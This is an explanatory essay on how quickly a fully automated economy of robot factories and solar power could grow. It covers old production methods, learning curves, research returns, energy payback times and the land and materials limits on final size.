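Today's factories are designed for expensive workers and cheap loans, so they save labour by using costly equipment that lasts for decades. In a fully automated economy, robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, and equipment, rather than labour, would be scarce. In the third part of his series, Binder calculates how fast the economy could grow if producers chose their methods again to suit those costs, using only methods that exist now or existed in the past.

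The change he trusts most is removing what serves only people. He drops offices, shops and payroll services entirely and takes 10% off the cost of vehicles and process buildings. If builders match the fastest known construction times, this raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

Equipment could also cost less if it didn't have to last. Suppose a factory's output is worth 80 cents a year after materials. It can use durable equipment that costs $1 and loses 5% of its value a year, or flimsier equipment that costs 70 cents and loses 15%. At 5% interest, the durable version costs 10 cents a year in interest and wear and the flimsy one 14 cents, so a firm today buys the durable version. But a network that reinvests everything would grow at 0.75 a year with the durable equipment (0.8 − 0.05) and 0.99 with the flimsy equipment (0.8 / 0.7 − 0.15).

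How far designers could take this is uncertain. A foundation has to bear its load and a cable has to carry its current, however short their working lives. Binder had an AI model estimate the possible saving for each kind of equipment, and he says no measurements support its figures.

Producers could also use more labour and less machinery. In Binder's model, half of all industries more than halve their equipment per unit of output, not counting robots and computers. But the estimates of how easily firms replace equipment with labour come from small differences in wages, and he applies them to a fall of more than 90%. Better management adds less. The best plants in an industry make about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, but Binder thinks only about a third of that lead comes from things AI could supply, such as good management.

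Input–output tables show that the maximum growth rate the US economy could reach if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, firms replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital needed for each unit of output. With machine workers, a 1947 steel mill that needs many workers and little equipment could be a better choice than a modern one.

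To test this, Binder identified 97 of the 398 products that had changed little enough to compare across the decades, and used a computer to select the best method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Each method comes with everything that went with it at the time, so a 1972 aluminium smelter has to use 1972 construction and legal services. The exceptions are robots and computers, which always come from 2017. The calculation mostly selected the oldest methods for heavy materials and 1987 methods for machinery.

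| Methods | Growth rate with short construction lags | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without facilities for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Old methods for the most comparable products, without facilities for people | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Old methods for all 97 products, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

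The fourth row is more trustworthy than the last. It compares products by physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, whereas the last row also compares some machinery by inflation-adjusted value, and a dollar of 1987 machine tools may not do as much work as a dollar of 2017 ones. Old plants also probably had fewer pollution controls, so part of the saving would disappear if society still wanted clean air.

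Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The upper end is higher than any rate in the table. The whole range assumes that the economy keeps its present energy sources and reinvests everything. With present-day solar power, growth would stay near 0.5 a year regardless of how the factories performed. The saving rule used earlier, with the same values, would lower the range to 0.6–1.3 a year, or a doubling every six and a half to 14 months.

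This speed-up happens only once. After every producer has switched to the best known methods, growth is faster but constant again.

### How learning could shorten each doubling

Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar assume that if robots and other machines become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. To estimate how long that would take, they use learning curves, which relate unit cost to cumulative production. They found no trustworthy curve for robots, so they collected figures for other industries. The last column converts their figures into the fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative production.

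| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and chips come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who count doublings of research spending rather than of production. Forethought assumes that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots does. ARK Invest doesn't publish the data behind its figure. From these figures, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

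The figure of three for the whole economy matches the earlier example of an accelerating network, which starts at one doubling a year and whose total time approaches six years. The table extends that example.

| Doublings | Time for each | Total time so far | Size of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | 12 months | 3 years | 8 times |
| 4th to 6th | 6 months | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 7th to 9th | 3 months | 5.25 years | 512 times |
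| 10th to 12th | 6 weeks | 5.6 years | 4,096 times |
| 13th to 15th | 3 weeks | 5.8 years | 32,768 times |

The total time would approach two years instead of six if the growth rate doubled after every doubling of the network, and ten years if it doubled after every five. The date at which a network gets very large therefore depends heavily on where the number of doublings falls between one and five.

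Cheaper robots alone wouldn't produce this acceleration. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year, but even free robots and computing would raise Binder's growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61 at current utilisation. To double the growth rate, learning also has to lower the cost of the machine tools, metals and buildings that make up most of the network. Construction accounts for almost a fifth of output, so if everything else became free but construction methods never improved, growth could rise very roughly fivefold.

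Learning curves also measure cost in money, and much of the past fall in cost came from saving labour. An automated network would gain little from saving more labour. The maximum growth rate of American industry fell after 1947 despite decades of learning. Engineers would presumably work on saving equipment once it was the scarce input, but the historical curves don't show how quickly they would succeed.

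Construction lags weaken the acceleration further. Suppose a network doubles every 14 months with a lag of half a year, as in the earlier calculation. If engineers repeatedly halve the equipment it needs, the doubling time falls to 8.6 months, then 5.6, then 3.9. Without the lag, each halving of equipment would also halve the doubling time. If the lag never shortened, growth would still accelerate, but the doubling times would shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total. A forecast in which the doublings converge on a fixed date therefore has to assume that construction gets faster, as well as that the network needs less equipment.

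### Whether research gets harder too quickly

The usual argument against acceleration is that new ideas are getting harder to find. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, cites the finding by Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years. The United States therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

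Binder replies that his estimate assumes no research at all. This answers the objection to his constant growth rate, but the objection still applies to a forecast of acceleration, which depends entirely on better methods.

Forethought's estimate already allows for the difficulty, though. If productivity doubles after three doublings of research effort, each doubling raises it by 26%. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year, or about 29% over the 13 years in which research effort has to double, so the estimate roughly matches the American record. But human researchers take more than a decade to double their effort, whereas a network that builds its own researchers could do it in about a year.

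The outcome depends on whether the return to research would hold up after many such doublings. The Foundation for American Innovation essay predicts that it will fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Suppose the growth rate doubles after three doublings of the network, then needs four more to double again, then five, and so on. The total time still converges, but to eight years instead of six. If the growth rate instead needs three doublings, then six, then twelve, each doubling of the growth rate takes another three years, so growth keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

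Erdil and Besiroglu, whose review of the objections to explosive growth came up earlier, argue that research could make up for diminishing returns elsewhere. In their model, doubling research effort multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Growth then accelerates as long as doubling all machines and AI workers multiplies output by more than 2^0.68, or about 1.6, before any gain from research. Hanson cautiously assumed 1.7. At that value, the growth rate falls by 15% with every doubling of capital if research is left out, but rises by about 6% if it is included.

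This margin is thin, since Hanson's assumption would again give slowing growth if the exponent fell from 0.32 to 0.2. According to the essay, nobody has good evidence that a value measured in today's economy would hold in one many times larger. Its example is a pizzeria that keeps finding cheaper ways to make pizza. Customers eventually want hamburgers instead, and the pizzeria's ideas may not help with those. An automated network has a similar problem if its engineers learn quickly about motors and slowly about cement.

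The essay's own forecast relies on the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity has grown by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. If productivity rose every year by 2% of its starting level, a network's growth rate would take 50 years to double. A network that doubled every year would run out of land and sunlight long before then. But the past gains come from economies whose research effort grew slowly, so they probably understate how much productivity could rise if the number of researchers doubled every year. The essay predicts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, and questions only whether world GDP could keep growing by 30% a year.

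In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One clear advantage is that an industrial network's output keeps doubling even if research stops. A disadvantage is that engineers have to build a new furnace before they can test it, and they can't finish testing how long its lining lasts until the lining wears out.

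### How a model reaches infinite output

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives infinite output in finite time from a model in which machines learn from data. Performing any task produces data that make machines better at that task. Firms give each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Better machines produce more output, which produces more data.

Data alone don't cause explosive growth in the model. If the amount of capital is fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls ever more slowly, as a power of time. For example, if the share fell in proportion to one over the square root of time, its level in year 10 wouldn't halve until year 40. People would keep doing many tasks that machines could do, because machines would be too expensive to spare for them.

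The result changes when the economy can also build more capital. If A is output per unit of capital, s is the share of output saved and δ (delta) is the yearly rate of wear, then

growth rate of output ≥ sA − δ

With a fixed A, the growth rate is constant. Farboodi and colleagues show that in their economy A rises as a fixed power of output, so growth speeds up as output rises. If that power is one-third, A doubles every time output doubles three times. Ignoring wear, the growth rate doubles with it. A network that starts growing at 0.69 a year would become infinite after 4.3 years because A rises gradually, compared with six years if A doubled all at once after every third doubling of output.

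To reach this result, they assume that data never go out of date, that enough data would let machines do any task, and that more data always make machines more productive, even if each addition helps less. They also treat all tasks as alike and assume that data from one task don't help with another, which they regard as pessimistic. If people always had to do some essential task, the weak-link limits described earlier would apply instead.

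The model also leaves out land, energy, ores and construction time. Output can become infinite only because A can rise without limit, which would require a factory to produce its own weight in equipment in an hour, then a minute, then a second. The paper shows that diminishing returns to data needn't prevent acceleration, but it gives no reason to expect acceleration to continue once factories approach physical limits.

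### How quickly an energy supply could double

Energy sets one such limit, because every physical process uses it. Lemoine's formula shows that an energy system's growth rate can't exceed one divided by its energy payback time, even if the system reinvests everything. A payback time of ten days would limit growth to 0.1 a day, or a doubling in about a week.

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. The fourth part of Binder's series describes a solar power system designed to last only one year. The design uses known physics but allows for decades of engineering progress. The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, that machines roll out and staple to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, turn sunlight into electricity, and each is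 half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

A square metre of this film weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make and produces an average of 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make it in just over a day. The complete system also needs aluminium cables and steel towers to carry power 1,000 km, and iron-air batteries to store some for the night. It takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make all of this.

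That figure leaves out the factories. An aluminium smelting cell has to run for about 16 days before the energy in the metal it has made equals the energy that went into the cell. In today's economy the cell works for years and its own energy cost hardly matters, but in a network that doubles every two weeks most cells are new. Binder adds up this burden over 36 processes and gets

1 = 10.4g + 154g²

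where g is the growth rate per day. The 10.4 is the payback time with free factories. The 154 is the sum, over all processes, of each process's share of the payback time multiplied by the days its plant must run to repay its own energy. Aluminium smelting alone accounts for 46 of it. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Free factories would allow a doubling every week.

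| Solar design | Energy payback time, without factories | Shortest doubling time, with factories | The same, with time to process materials and build plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

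Delays in moving materials between sites would lengthen these times. Even with a 12-day delay at every step of the supply chain, Binder's four designs could double in about ten days to a month. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, the design in the last row would take 32 days to double, not counting delays.

The result is a bound on how fast the energy supply could grow if nothing else held it back. Some of the parts are also unproven. Researchers have run the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a year, and nobody mass-produces the double-layer panels. Binder used AI models to help design the system and size its factories. He thinks the payback time of about ten days is fairly robust because the energy is spread over many components, so an error in one changes the total only a little. An error that affects all the factories would matter more.

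### Why robots and chips may be slower

If today's industry got all its energy free, Binder's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Makers of machine tools and steel would then become the bottleneck. A solar power system that can double in two weeks would therefore be limited by the slower growth of the rest of industry.

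Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow growth much, because their machines can quickly produce enough material to replace themselves. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, partly because their supply chains are much longer. He used basic physics to work out the least equipment needed to make panels, but nobody can do that for these products.

The faster an economy grows, the more it loses by relying on products that take a long time to make, such as advanced chips. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in production. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 86-fold in that time, so each dollar of materials and equipment committed at the start is equivalent to 86 dollars when the chip is finished. If manufacturers cut the time to 30 days, as Binder assumes AI could do, the factor is still more than four. Chip plants also need time to reach full output. A network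 might therefore grow faster with simpler chips that take less time to make, even if its robots worked less well.

### Organisms and nanotechnology

Some animals reproduce much faster than any industrial system, and Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought use them to guess how fast machines could eventually double. At 29°C, a fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become about 200 in eight days, doubling in little more than a day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest doubling time robots could ever reach is days or weeks.

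These comparisons are speculative. A fly or a rat eats food that other organisms have already made, so it has low closure. Plants and microbes depend less on other organisms. The tiny duckweed *Wolffia* is the fastest-growing plant known, according to the Salk Institute (2021), where biologists study how plants give up growth for other functions, such as roots and defence against pests. An industrial network has to make far more different things than a duckweed does, and each one takes up capacity that could have gone into copying the network.

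Binder makes a similar objection about microbes. Some double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or send energy over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought suggest that future replicators could multiply first and then build more complicated machines when instructed, but they concede that nobody can program a fruit fly to do this.

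A reader of their essay objected that evolution did not select for the fastest possible doubling time, so engineers might build something that doubles faster than organisms do. That is a fair criticism of treating organisms as an upper limit on growth rates. Organisms show only that some complicated things can copy themselves within days under good conditions.

Nanotechnology, or building with machines on the scale of molecules, is the last of Forethought's three stages, after AI-directed human labour and robot factories. Smaller machines have less distance to cover and more surface area relative to their volume for taking in material. Feynman's miniature machine shop relies on the same effect. But no working system of this kind exists, so nobody can say what equipment it would need or how often it would fail.

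Binder thinks the doubling time of even very advanced nanotechnology would still be measured in weeks if it stored power overnight or sent it across a country, because its batteries and cables would obey the same physics as today's. If it used sunlight where it was collected and stopped at night, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. These estimates consider only energy requirements, so they shouldn't be used as forecasts.

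### What limits the final size

The table shows how far a network the size of today's world economy could grow before reaching various limits, if its energy use rose from today's 18 terawatts in proportion to its output. The accelerating case uses the earlier schedule, in which the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every third doubling.

| Limit | Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Years at one doubling a year | Years at one every six months | Years if growth accelerates |
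|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat similar in effect to doubling carbon dioxide | 100 times | 6.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Advanced solar panels on all land | 330 times | 8.4 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 11,000 times | 13.4 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The case in the last row can't happen, since no panel turns all sunlight into power and people would presumably want some of the sunlight. Waste heat is a softer limit than land, because society could choose to accept some warming or reflect more sunlight back into space. Floating panels could add solar power from the oceans at a higher cost.

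Materials could run short before land does. Binder's solar design would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain to supply 100 terawatts, which is less than six times today's energy use. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, and he thinks a design without caesium should be possible. Covering all land with these panels would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than three times the resources he counts. Panels that last one year would also leave an enormous amount of material to recycle once growth stopped.

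Forethought argues that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people found substitutes and used materials more efficiently. But land did hold back output before steam power, and efficiency has limits. The best plants already make iron and aluminium with about twice the chemical minimum of energy, so once the energy supply stopped growing, the annual tonnage of new metal could at most roughly double.

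The closer these limits are, the less doublings can speed up. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that robots could double in hours before the Earth ran out of room. Their calculation starts with fewer than 100,000 humanoids and ends with 100 trillion, running on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings, which gives plenty of opportunity for learning.

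But the factories, mines and power stations behind the robots start from a much larger base. If learning depends on how much the whole network grows, the network can double only about eight times before solar panels cover all land. If it takes three of these doublings to halve the doubling time, the doubling time would fall from one year to about seven weeks. If it takes five, it would fall to about four months, and it would approach a day only if it takes one. These figures may be too cautious for new kinds of equipment, such as the plastic solar film, which would start from almost nothing and could improve much further. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest.

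Growth could continue in space. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, enough for another 31 doublings, which would in theory take 31 years at one doubling a year. But shipments between planets take months or years, and waiting for them would delay construction unless each new site could make nearly everything it needed.
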